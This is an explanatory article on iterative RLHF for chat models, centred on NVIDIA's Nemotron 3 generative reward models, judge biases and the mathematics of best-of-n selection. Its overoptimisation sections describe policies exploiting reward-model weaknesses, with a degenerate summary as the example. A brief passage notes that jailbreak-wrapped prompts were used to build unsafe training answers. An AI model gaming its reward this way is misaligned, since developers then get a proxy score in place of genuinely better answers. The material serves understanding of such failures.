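# Iterative RLHF for chat models using best-of-n selection by a generative reward model

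## How chat models learn from human preferences, and what a chat teacher is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. Two stages usually come first: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce example answers. Developers often repeat RLHF, starting each round from the improved model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA (June 2026), describes one such procedure. Part of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model's conversational skill comes from a "chat teacher", a specialised copy that went through several rounds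 of RLHF before NVIDIA transferred its behaviour to the released model.

### Why conversation has no automatic checker

A computer can check the answers to many tasks, for example by running a program's tests or verifying a sum. Training on checks like these is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A request for help with an awkward email has no such check. Many different replies would work, and their quality depends on tone, length, tact and a correct guess at what the user wanted. Such requests are common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sorted prompts that customers had sent to early versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% were classification or question answering.

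Formulas are poor measures of quality. ROUGE, a long-standing measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared it with the choices of hired labellers. On pairs of summaries from an ordinary fine-tuned model, ROUGE matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time. On pairs of better summaries, from a model trained on human preferences, it matched them about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

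SFT avoids the problem by imitating example answers, but good examples are slow and expensive to write, and there is rarely one correct example of politeness or creativity. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Learning from comparisons is older than chat models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. About an hour of these choices was enough to teach the robot a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

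### From comparisons to a reward model

An item of preference data consists of a prompt, two answers and a person's choice between them. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. They may have preferred it for its accuracy, its caution or simply its length, and the data do not show which.

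To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so the data contain much honest disagreement. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a more recent NVIDIA mixture, taken from an earlier Nemotron model. It combines a preference collection called HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and a commercially usable part of a set of about 140,000 votes from a public site where visitors compare chatbots.

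A reward model turns such choices into a score for any answer, including answers that nobody has compared. The usual bridge between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The symbol $x$ stands for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer the person chose and $y_l$ for the answer they rejected. The left side is the probability of that choice. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts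 how likely one is to beat the other.

To build a Bradley–Terry reward model, developers typically take a language model, replace its output layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 means little by itself. The fit is far from perfect. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72% of the time and those of other labellers about 70%, roughly as often as the labellers agreed with each other.

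Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat teacher was trained using a newer kind of judge called a generative reward model (GenRM). A GenRM is a language model that writes out its reasoning about the candidate answers before scoring them.

### Training the policy on the scores

In reinforcement learning, the model under training is the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over all possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. If score were all that counted, the policy could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from a reference policy:

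$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts from the training set $\mathcal{D}$ and the policy's answers to them. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is often the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, in nats. The penalty is this divergence multiplied by the positive number $\beta$. If the policy is a hundred times as likely as the reference policy to give an answer, the log-ratio for that answer is about 4.6 nats, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.46 points of reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement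 Learning* (2026) describes a typical implementation, in which the reward arrives once, at the end of the answer, while the penalty builds up token by token.

Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep its answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second purpose affects how far the scores can be trusted, because the reward model has no human comparisons to draw on when it scores text unlike anything its labellers read.

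The method improved answers so much that labellers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and overoptimisation

Training raises the score in the objective, called the proxy reward. This score stands in for the gold reward, the standard developers care about, which is people's own judgement or, in experiments, that of a larger model used in their place.

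Suppose a call centre wants satisfied callers but pays its staff to keep calls short. At first, calls get shorter and callers are more satisfied, because staff stop putting people on hold and get to the point. Later, staff start hanging up on difficult cases, so calls keep getting shorter but callers get angrier. In this example, brevity is the proxy reward and satisfaction is the gold reward. Overoptimisation means raising the proxy reward past the point where the gold reward stops rising or falls. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

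*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives a narrower definition, which requires the true reward to fall as the proxy reward rises. The wider definition also covers a plateau, where further training raises the proxy reward but not the true reward. This matters for chat models because a developer who watches only the proxy reward cannot tell a plateau from real improvement.

Language models show the same pattern as the call centre. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against one reward model, optimising each more heavily than the last. Labellers preferred the lightly optimised summaries to those of the starting model. With heavier optimisation their approval fell, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with their choices. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the overoptimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly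 postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in swearing.

Asking people at every stage of such an experiment is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They defined its output as the gold reward and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. This makes the gold reward cheap to measure, but "gold" then means agreement with another model.

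### Specialist teachers and the chat teacher

Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active per token. After SFT, NVIDIA trained it on about fifteen areas in a single RLVR run, including mathematics, software engineering, safety and chat. The more areas such a run includes, the fewer examples each contributes to a training batch, and the weaker its signal becomes. Each batch held 16 answers to each of 512 prompts, or 8,192 answers in total, so an even split across areas would have given chat about 34 prompts.

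To address this, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers, each with its own data and recipe, and then merged them into one general model, the student. The merging uses on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an answer and the relevant teacher's probabilities provide a training signal for every token. The chat teacher is the specialist for conversation. Its reward comes from a GenRM, whereas the software engineering teacher's reward in its final stage comes from hidden tests. The released model's conversational style comes only partly from the chat teacher. The shared RLVR run also included chat, and NVIDIA mixed RLHF data into the training of the instruction-following and factuality teacher to preserve the quality of its answers.

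The approach spread quickly during 2026. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace it to MiMo Flash v2 in January, followed by DeepSeek V4 in April. They explain it partly by the fact that a run mixing mathematics, code and agentic work eventually trades one skill off against another, and partly by the fact that separate teams can train specialists in parallel. Later models differ in how many specialists they use. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve and *Motif 3* (2026) seven. The model in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has two, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and an "alignment expert" for helpfulness, safety and conversation. NVIDIA's own successor, presented in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), also has an alignment teacher. Other 2026 models, including GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1, used different recipes.

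Separate training also helps when the reward is only a proxy. Developers can evaluate a chat specialist by itself, so they may notice that it has overoptimised the reward before the student learns its behaviour.

### The loop from start to finish

With the chat teacher as the example, the whole process runs as follows.

1. People compare answers, and developers train a reward model on their judgements. NVIDIA built the chat teacher's GenRM on Ultra's own SFT model, and NVIDIA has released it for anyone to download.
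2. The policy receives a prompt, perhaps from someone who has to tell a flatmate that the rent is overdue, and writes several answers.
3. The GenRM reads the answers in pairs, reasons about their merits and gives scores. One draft may be kind but vague, another clear but curt. Developers can supply a principle, a written criterion such as "be direct", for it to judge by.
4. A training step makes the better-scoring answers more likely and the others less so.
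5. After many batches of steps 2 to 4, which together make up one round, developers test the policy on chat benchmarks and look for weaknesses. They collect data aimed at those weaknesses, may change the principles, and begin the next round from step 2.
6. When the rounds are over, distillation carries the teacher's behaviour into the student.

Human judgement enters this loop in step 1, and again in step 5 to the extent that the benchmarks reflect what people want. Between those steps, the policy trains against a proxy for that judgement. Earlier designs asked people for judgements more often. Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons throughout training and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them, although most of their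 data came from SFT models. NVIDIA lists as a strength of its GenRM that new principles can redirect it from round to round without retraining. This reduces the work in each round, but it also means a flaw in the judge can last from one round to the next.

### Two places for best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection, which many authors call rejection sampling, means sampling n answers to a prompt and keeping the one the reward model ranks highest. Different training recipes use it at different stages.

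For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used best-of-n selection to prepare SFT data, before the loop begins. It took opening prompts from collections of real chatbot conversations, sampled several replies to each from GLM-5, another laboratory's model, and had a GenRM pick the best. A language model playing the user then continued the conversation, for example by asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. NVIDIA deliberately used some earlier replies that were not the best available, so that the model would learn to recover from a poor start, and SFT trained only on the final reply. The GenRM used here cannot have been the Ultra-based one from step 1, because NVIDIA built that one on the model produced by SFT.

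The chat teacher's own rounds use RLHF instead. The policy writes the answers itself, and the GenRM's overall scores serve as the reward. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* does not describe a best-of-n step in these rounds.

Meta's Llama models use the other arrangement, with selection inside every round. According to Lambert and Timbers, each later round of Llama 2 (2023) combined best-of-n selection with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Llama 3 (2024) dropped reinforcement learning from the loop. In each of its six rounds, the policy wrote several answers per prompt, the reward model selected the best, and SFT used the selected answers. The next stage trained the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the best models from each round were the starting point for the next round.

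## How a generative reward model judges answers

Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, a generative reward model (GenRM) writes out its reasoning before it gives scores. NVIDIA trained a separate GenRM for each model in the Nemotron 3 series: Nano (December 2025), Super (March 2026) and Ultra (June 2026). *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the basic method, which the two later GenRMs extend.

### One judgement, step by step

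The reward model's input is a conversation that ends with a user message, plus two candidate answers to that message. Nemotron models write out private reasoning before they reply, but NVIDIA includes only the finished answers in the input.

The judge first writes an analysis of each answer's strengths and weaknesses. It then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (extremely helpful), and finally gives the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. A ranking of 1 means the first answer is much better, 2 means better and 3 means slightly better. Rankings of 4, 5 and 6 mean the second answer is slightly better, better and much better. The scale has no middle value, so the judge has to choose one answer even when both are equally good.

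In the example of the flatmate's overdue rent, suppose the first draft states the amount owed, proposes a date and is friendly. The second is just as friendly but leaves out the amount. The judge might point out this omission, score the drafts 4 and 3 respectively, and give the pair a ranking score of 2.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions given to an earlier NVIDIA judge. The judge had to consider correctness, clarity, whether the answer does what the user asked, relevance, and a suitable level of detail. It also had to be "as strict as possible" when scoring, and to rank one answer above the other even if their helpfulness scores were equal. The ranking can therefore record a difference too small to show on a five-point scale, and in Nano's training it broke ties.

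A GenRM samples its words like any language model, so it can give the same pair different scores on different runs. It is also slow because its output can be long. In the model card (the documentation published with a model) for the Nano judge, NVIDIA (2025) gives an example query with the question "What about 1+2?" and two answers, 4 and 3. The example settings allow up to 16,384 tokens of output, even for this simple question.

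### Training the judge by reinforcement learning

NVIDIA built the Nano judge on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It then trained the judge by reinforcement learning. A friendly email has no automatic checker, but a judgement about two emails does if people have already compared them, because a program can measure how far the judge's scores are from theirs. The reward is:

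$$R = -\big(|s_1 - t_1| + |s_2 - t_2| + C_2\,|s_3 - t_3| + C_1 F\big)$$

The judge gives the two answers helpfulness scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a ranking $s_3$. The matching labels in the data are $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required layout and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA set $C_1 = 10$ and $C_2 = 1$. A perfect judgement earns 0, and every error takes points away.

If people scored the two drafts to the flatmate 5 and 2 and ranked the pair 1, the judge's scores of 4 and 3 and its ranking of 2 are each off by one point, so the reward is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3. The judge picked the right winner but understated the margin. Scores of 2 and 3 with a ranking of 4 would pick the wrong winner and get a reward of −3 − 1 − 3 = −7.

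Wang and colleagues had used the same formula with $C_1 = 100$. The worst possible judgement in the correct layout loses 13 points (4 + 4 + 5), so their setting penalised a layout error more heavily than any misjudgement. With $C_1 = 10$, the worst misjudgement is penalised more heavily than a layout error.

The training algorithm is GRPO, which samples a group of outputs for the same input and reinforces those with above-average rewards for the group. NVIDIA sampled eight judgements for each pair, with 128 pairs in a batch. If the eight rewards average −5, a judgement with a reward of −3 becomes more likely, along with the reasoning that led to it. But the reward depends only on the scores in the judgement, so muddled reasoning that leads to the right scores is rewarded as much as sound reasoning.

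DeepSeek used a cruder reward for its own judge, DeepSeek-GRM. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave +1 when the best answer received the highest score and −1 otherwise. Under that rule, the two judgements of the flatmate drafts would earn +1 and −1, regardless of the margin. The researchers also found that the model's written critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, when they told it in advance which answer was best. They sometimes did this to collect example judgements for an earlier training stage.

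### The preference data

NVIDIA trained the Nano judge on HelpSteer3, votes from the chatbot comparison site LMArena, and a synthetic safety set.

HelpSteer3's preference collection contains 40,476 comparisons. About 46% concern general requests, and the rest cover code, science and languages other than English. The prompts come mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 models wrote the answers. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions served as annotators, and three to five of them judged each pair. They rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and stated how strongly they preferred one answer, on a scale that, like the judge's, had no option for a tie. Wang and colleagues barred the annotators from using language models.

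The labels are unusually consistent. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.89. This is partly because Wang and colleagues filtered the data. For each pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. They also excluded pairs whose average preference rounded to zero from reward model training. The filtering removes careless labels, but it also removes cases in which sensible people differ, and matters of taste are common in chat.

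NVIDIA built the safety set without having people compare answers. It took harmful and harmless prompts and used five open models to generate good and bad answers to each. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is safe and the bad one is unsafe. NVIDIA often got the unsafe answer by wrapping the prompt in a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's safeguards. For a harmless prompt, the good answer helps and the bad one refuses without reason. The harmless prompts keep the judge from learning that refusing is always the safe choice.

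Every training pair appears twice, once with the answers in each order, so a judge that always favoured the first answer would be wrong on one of the two copies.

### Accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench

Developers test judges on pairs of answers for which the better one is already known. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts in four areas: chat, mathematics, code and safety. Its chat answers come from a single strong model, with errors planted in some of them, at times by changing one word, and people then checked the results. JudgeBench has 350 pairs that test whether a judge can tell a correct answer from an incorrect one in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. A pairwise judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct answer in both orders.

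The Nano judge scored 87.3% on RM-Bench and 87.4% on JudgeBench. On RM-Bench, it scored 96.9% in mathematics, 94.4% in safety, 81.4% in code and 76.5% in chat. Chat is its weakest area, even though RLHF uses the judge mainly to improve chat.

Even the chat score is too narrow for a chat model, because it measures only how often the judge notices a planted error. A reply to a flatmate can be free of errors and still have the wrong tone. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) criticized both benchmarks on similar grounds and built a third, PrincipleBench, from unpublished HelpSteer3 annotations. Its 487 pairs test for faults such as repetition, irrelevant material and awkward phrasing. The team included a pair only if all three annotators agreed on whether each answer had the fault.

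### From Nano to Super to Ultra: judging by written principles

People reward different qualities in different settings. *RLBFF* notes that the top comment on some Reddit forums is the funniest one, while on a mathematics forum it tends to be the most correct. A judge trained only on the winning answers must infer which quality made them win, so NVIDIA gives the judge principles to apply.

To train judges on principles, Wang and colleagues started with paragraphs of human feedback on single answers in HelpSteer3. A language model turned each paragraph into criteria that an answer either meets or fails, such as "clarity: yes", and had to cite the words that supported each one. They kept a criterion only if another annotator's feedback on the same answer contained a similar one. This cut about 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, with 1,414 distinct wordings. Three volunteers checked a sample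 of 126, and their majority view matched the extracted criterion 88.9% of the time.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adopts the idea, using a judge that starts from the same Qwen3 model as Nano's but accepts principles. NVIDIA used these principles to guide Super's behaviour on topics such as safety and the model's own identity. It also added newer preference data to the judge's training. According to the judge's model card, *Qwen3 Nemotron 235B A22B GenRM 2603* (2026), this data includes further chat and safety examples.

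For Ultra, NVIDIA replaced the Qwen3-based judge with one trained from Ultra's own SFT model on more data, so that judge and policy are the same size. It made the change because it had observed that larger and more capable policies more often exploit weaknesses in the reward model, particularly when the reward model is smaller or weaker than they are. The Qwen3-based judge had more than seven times as many parameters as Nano and about twice as many as Super, but fewer than half as many as Ultra.

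The new judge's model card (NVIDIA, 2026) includes an example of how a principle can affect a judgement. A user asks about the weather in Los Angeles. One answer says that the model has no access to real-time data, and the other gives the city's usual temperature range. A judge considering only general helpfulness could reasonably prefer the second. The principle requires the answer to state that the model lacks real-time data, which favours the first.

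When developers supply several principles, the Ultra judge gives two helpfulness scores and a ranking for each principle, then two overall scores and an overall ranking. If the principles are "be direct" and "be kind", a blunt draft to the flatmate might win on directness and lose on kindness. Under the model card's instructions, the judge must "synthesize an overall judgment", and only the overall scores serve as the reward. The judge therefore balances directness against kindness in its reasoning. If developers supply no principle, the judge uses general helpfulness.

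### The case for generative judges over Bradley–Terry models

To justify using a GenRM, *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies as evidence that GenRMs generalise better than Bradley–Terry models and so reduce the risk that a policy learns to exploit the reward model. One of these studies, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, trained both kinds of model on the same data. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of its comparisons, with the later Nano judge for reference.

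| Reward model | Training data | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench chat | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, 70B | All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 68.9 |
| GenRM, 49B | All of HelpSteer3 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Bradley–Terry, 70B | HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 82.4 | 86.2 | 69.4 |
| GenRM, 49B | HelpSteer3, multilingual part | 84.2 | 77.2 | 72.3 |
| Nano judge (GenRM), 235B | HelpSteer3, LMArena votes, safety set | 87.3 | 76.5 | 87.4 |

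The GenRMs score higher overall than the Bradley–Terry models on both benchmarks, and most of their lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and code. When trained on the multilingual data, the GenRM scored 91.9% in mathematics and the Bradley–Terry model scored 82.4%. In chat, the two tied when trained on all the data, but the Bradley–Terry model won by nine points when trained on the multilingual part. That Bradley–Terry model also beat the much larger Nano judge in chat. This is likely because working through a problem in writing helps a judge more when it checks a calculation or a program than when it assesses an ordinary reply.

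A GenRM has to be trained from a model that can already reason. Wang and colleagues trained one from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, and it scored 53.4% on JudgeBench. A Bradley–Terry model trained from the same Llama model on the same data scored 68.9%, and the GenRM that started from a reasoning model scored 75.1%.

This may also explain why DeepSeek's results look so different. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a GenRM from the same 27-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, with compatible data. The GenRM averaged slightly higher across their benchmarks, 69.9 against 68.6. But the Bradley–Terry model scored higher on a set of questions with checkable answers, 66.7 against 59.8, which is the reverse of NVIDIA's finding for mathematics and code. It also scored higher on a set of human preferences, 68.3 against 64.7. The GenRM's advantage came from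 the other two benchmarks, mainly RMB, where it led by 11 points.

DeepSeek's main argument for GenRMs is that they can improve with extra computation. A Bradley–Terry model gives an answer the same score every time, but a GenRM can judge the same answers many times, weigh different considerations each time, and add up the scores. With 32 judgements, the DeepSeek judge's average rose from 69.9 to 71.0, and to 72.8 when a second model filtered out the weaker judgements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, averaging 32 judgements raised the best JudgeBench score from 75.1% to 78.6%.

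A judge's accuracy also depends on the criteria it uses. DeepSeek-GRM writes its own principles for each question before judging, and without this step its average score fell from 69.9 to 67.5. In an earlier test on hard chat comparisons, Liu, Wang and colleagues gave principles to models that had no special training as judges. Principles that GPT-4o wrote for itself barely changed its accuracy (75.9%, against 76.1% without them). When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct judgements, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 77.8% and a Gemma model's rose from 59.1% to 68.0%. These gains show what good principles could achieve, but a developer writing new ones cannot count on them, because selecting principles this way requires knowing the right verdicts in advance.

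A Bradley–Terry model needs about as much computation per judgement as generating one token, whereas a GenRM may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues estimated that a GenRM uses more than a hundred times as much computation per judgement. Training on all of HelpSteer3 took 3,264 node-hours (hours on a machine with eight H100 chips) for the GenRM and 30 for the Bradley–Terry model. In May 2025 they concluded that GenRMs were much less practical for RLHF, but by December NVIDIA was using one to train Nano.

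### Position, length, style and family

Language models that judge answers make systematic errors, and a policy trained on their scores can learn to exploit those errors. Most measurements of these errors come from general-purpose models prompted to act as judges, without training like that of NVIDIA's GenRMs. The measurements are useful for deciding which errors to look for in GenRMs, but the errors may be larger or smaller there.

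**Position.** *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, showed each pair of answers in both orders. When judging overall quality, the models gave the same verdict both times in 70.3% of cases on average. In 16.4% they chose the answer shown first both times, and in 5.4% the one shown second. They favoured the first position in all five languages tested, most strongly in English. The people who labelled HelpSteer3 showed almost no preference for either position, averaging −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3.

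The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Answers compared in RLHF usually are, because they come from the same policy. Training the judge on each pair in both orders should reduce the bias. As a further precaution, NVIDIA had the Nano judge assess each answer twice, in different positions, during RLHF.

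In *PRIMEAPE*, some judges favoured longer answers much more than people did, by 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and 9.9 points for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured them slightly less than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that length bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned on one family may fail on another.

Training data can be a source of the bias toward longer answers. HelpSteer3's guidelines told annotators to choose the shorter of two tied answers, yet the answers they preferred were on average 19.4% longer in code, 8.7% longer in general requests and 3.6% longer in the multilingual part. Wang and colleagues tested two Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs of short answers, one right and one wrong, and found more length bias in the model trained on the English data than in the one trained on the multilingual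 data. The English-data model chose correctly 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. The multilingual-data model's accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

Judges also reward formatting such as headings, bold type and bullet points. *Judging the Judges* measured style bias from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction, and warns that this bias could disadvantage models that use little formatting.

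RM-Bench tests whether length and formatting affect a judge's accuracy. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one in its easy pairs, and shorter or more lightly formatted in its hard pairs. NVIDIA's Nano judge scored 94.0% on the easy pairs and 77.4% on the hard ones. The Bradley–Terry model trained on multilingual data, which gives a score without written reasoning, did better on the hard pairs, at 80.0%. Written reasoning therefore does not by itself prevent a bias toward longer or more heavily formatted answers.

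Judges tend to prefer text from themselves or from related models. Evidence on the size of this effect is thin. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a range of 10–25%, but this summarises documented biases and is not its own measurement. It recommends using a judge from a different family. NVIDIA did so for Nano and Super, whose judges came from Qwen3, but Ultra's judge and policy share an SFT model. Both answers in each comparison come from that policy, so a general preference for the family's text would not favour either one. The judge could still favour the answer that sounds more like the shared SFT model, and swapping the answers' positions would not remove that bias.

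## How best-of-n selection works and how its winners are used in training

Developers can use best-of-n selection without training the policy by showing the user the top-ranked answer, but then every reply requires generating and judging n answers. Training the policy on the winners moves that computation into the training run, and the policy learns to write similar answers on the first attempt.

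### What selection does to the policy

Suppose the reward model gives every possible answer a different score. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that one fresh answer from the policy scores $r$ or less. The winner scores $r$ or less only if all n answers do, and the answers are independent, so

$$P(\text{winner's score} \le r) = F(r)^n.$$

If 10% of the policy's answers exceed a given score, the best of 16 independently sampled answers will exceed it about 81% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{16}$).

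The winner of a best-of-n selection beats one more fresh answer with probability n/(n + 1). The fresh answer beats the winner only if it is the best of all n + 1 answers. By symmetry, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so this happens with probability 1/(n + 1).

The KL divergence takes one more step. Let $u = F(r(y))$ be an answer's percentile among the policy's own answers. A policy has so many possible answers that $u$ is practically continuous, and for ordinary samples it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For winners, the probability of a percentile below $u$ is $u^n$, which gives a density of $nu^{n-1}$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. With n = 16, the very best answer becomes 16 times as likely and the median answer 2,048 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this multiplier over the winners:

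$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The middle step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ over the winners.

The table applies these formulas. The last column gives the winner's expected score in standard deviations above the policy's average, assuming that scores follow a normal distribution.

| n | Chance of beating one fresh answer | KL divergence (nats) | Expected best score |
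|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Each row uses four times as many samples as the one above it, but the added gain shrinks: 1.03 standard deviations, then 0.74, then 0.58. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) finds similar diminishing returns using a different argument. Under strong assumptions, best-of-n acts like a preference for high reward whose strength grows roughly with the square root of log n.

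### When answers repeat or scores tie

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability $1/2^n$. As n grows, the probability of the better output rises from 1/2 towards 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps rising without limit. The win rate also falls short of n/(n + 1), levelling off at 75% because the opponent gives the same good output half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

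The size of the error depends on how likely the original policy was to write the winning answer. The formula is close when n times that probability is far below 1, because the samples rarely repeat, but it can be badly wrong when the product is far above 1. In tests with Google's Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at about 20 samples for the prompt "What is the capital of France?". Two long answers, such as emails to a flatmate, will almost never match word for word, so repeats cause very little error for most chat.

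Tied scores have the same effect, and a judge with a five-point scale produces many of them. Suppose a fifth of the policy's answers get the top score and selection breaks ties at random. Selection can then at most discard the other four fifths, so the divergence stays below log 5, or 1.61 nats, however many answers the policy generates. Plots that rely on the formula therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved the policy, which makes best-of-n look worse than it is compared with reinforcement learning.

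### The link to the reinforcement learning objective

Best-of-n is closely related to the standard objective of reward minus a KL penalty weighted by $\beta$. The policy that maximises that objective is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Best-of-n multiplies each probability by $nu^{n-1}$, where $u$ is the answer's percentile, and this can be written in the same form as $n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, conclude that best-of-n is the exact solution of the standard objective when the reward is $\log u$ and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. A larger n therefore corresponds to a weaker penalty, with n = 5 matching $\beta = 0.25$ and n = 16 matching about 0.07. Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found essentially the same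 equivalence.

Percentiles depend only on the order of the answers, so doubling every score or stretching the top of the scale does not change them. The logarithm also makes the method better at avoiding bad answers than at finding excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises $\log u$ by 3.9, while moving from the 50th to the 100th raises it by only 0.7. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties make the reward harder to exploit, but the properties do not rule out exploitation. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) found in *From Curiosity to Caution* that accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew, and they propose a more cautious selection rule.

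### Selection when the judge only compares pairs

NVIDIA's GenRM evaluates two answers at a time. It gives each one a helpfulness score, but the scale has only five values, so many answers would tie, and an answer's score may change depending on which other answer it is paired with. Choosing the best of 16 answers therefore takes a planned series of comparisons, each of which may use thousands of tokens.

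| Schedule | Comparisons | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 | 2,016 |
| Knockout tournament | n − 1 | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| Running champion | n − 1 | 3 | 15 | 63 |
| Each answer against one outside answer | n | 4 | 16 | 64 |

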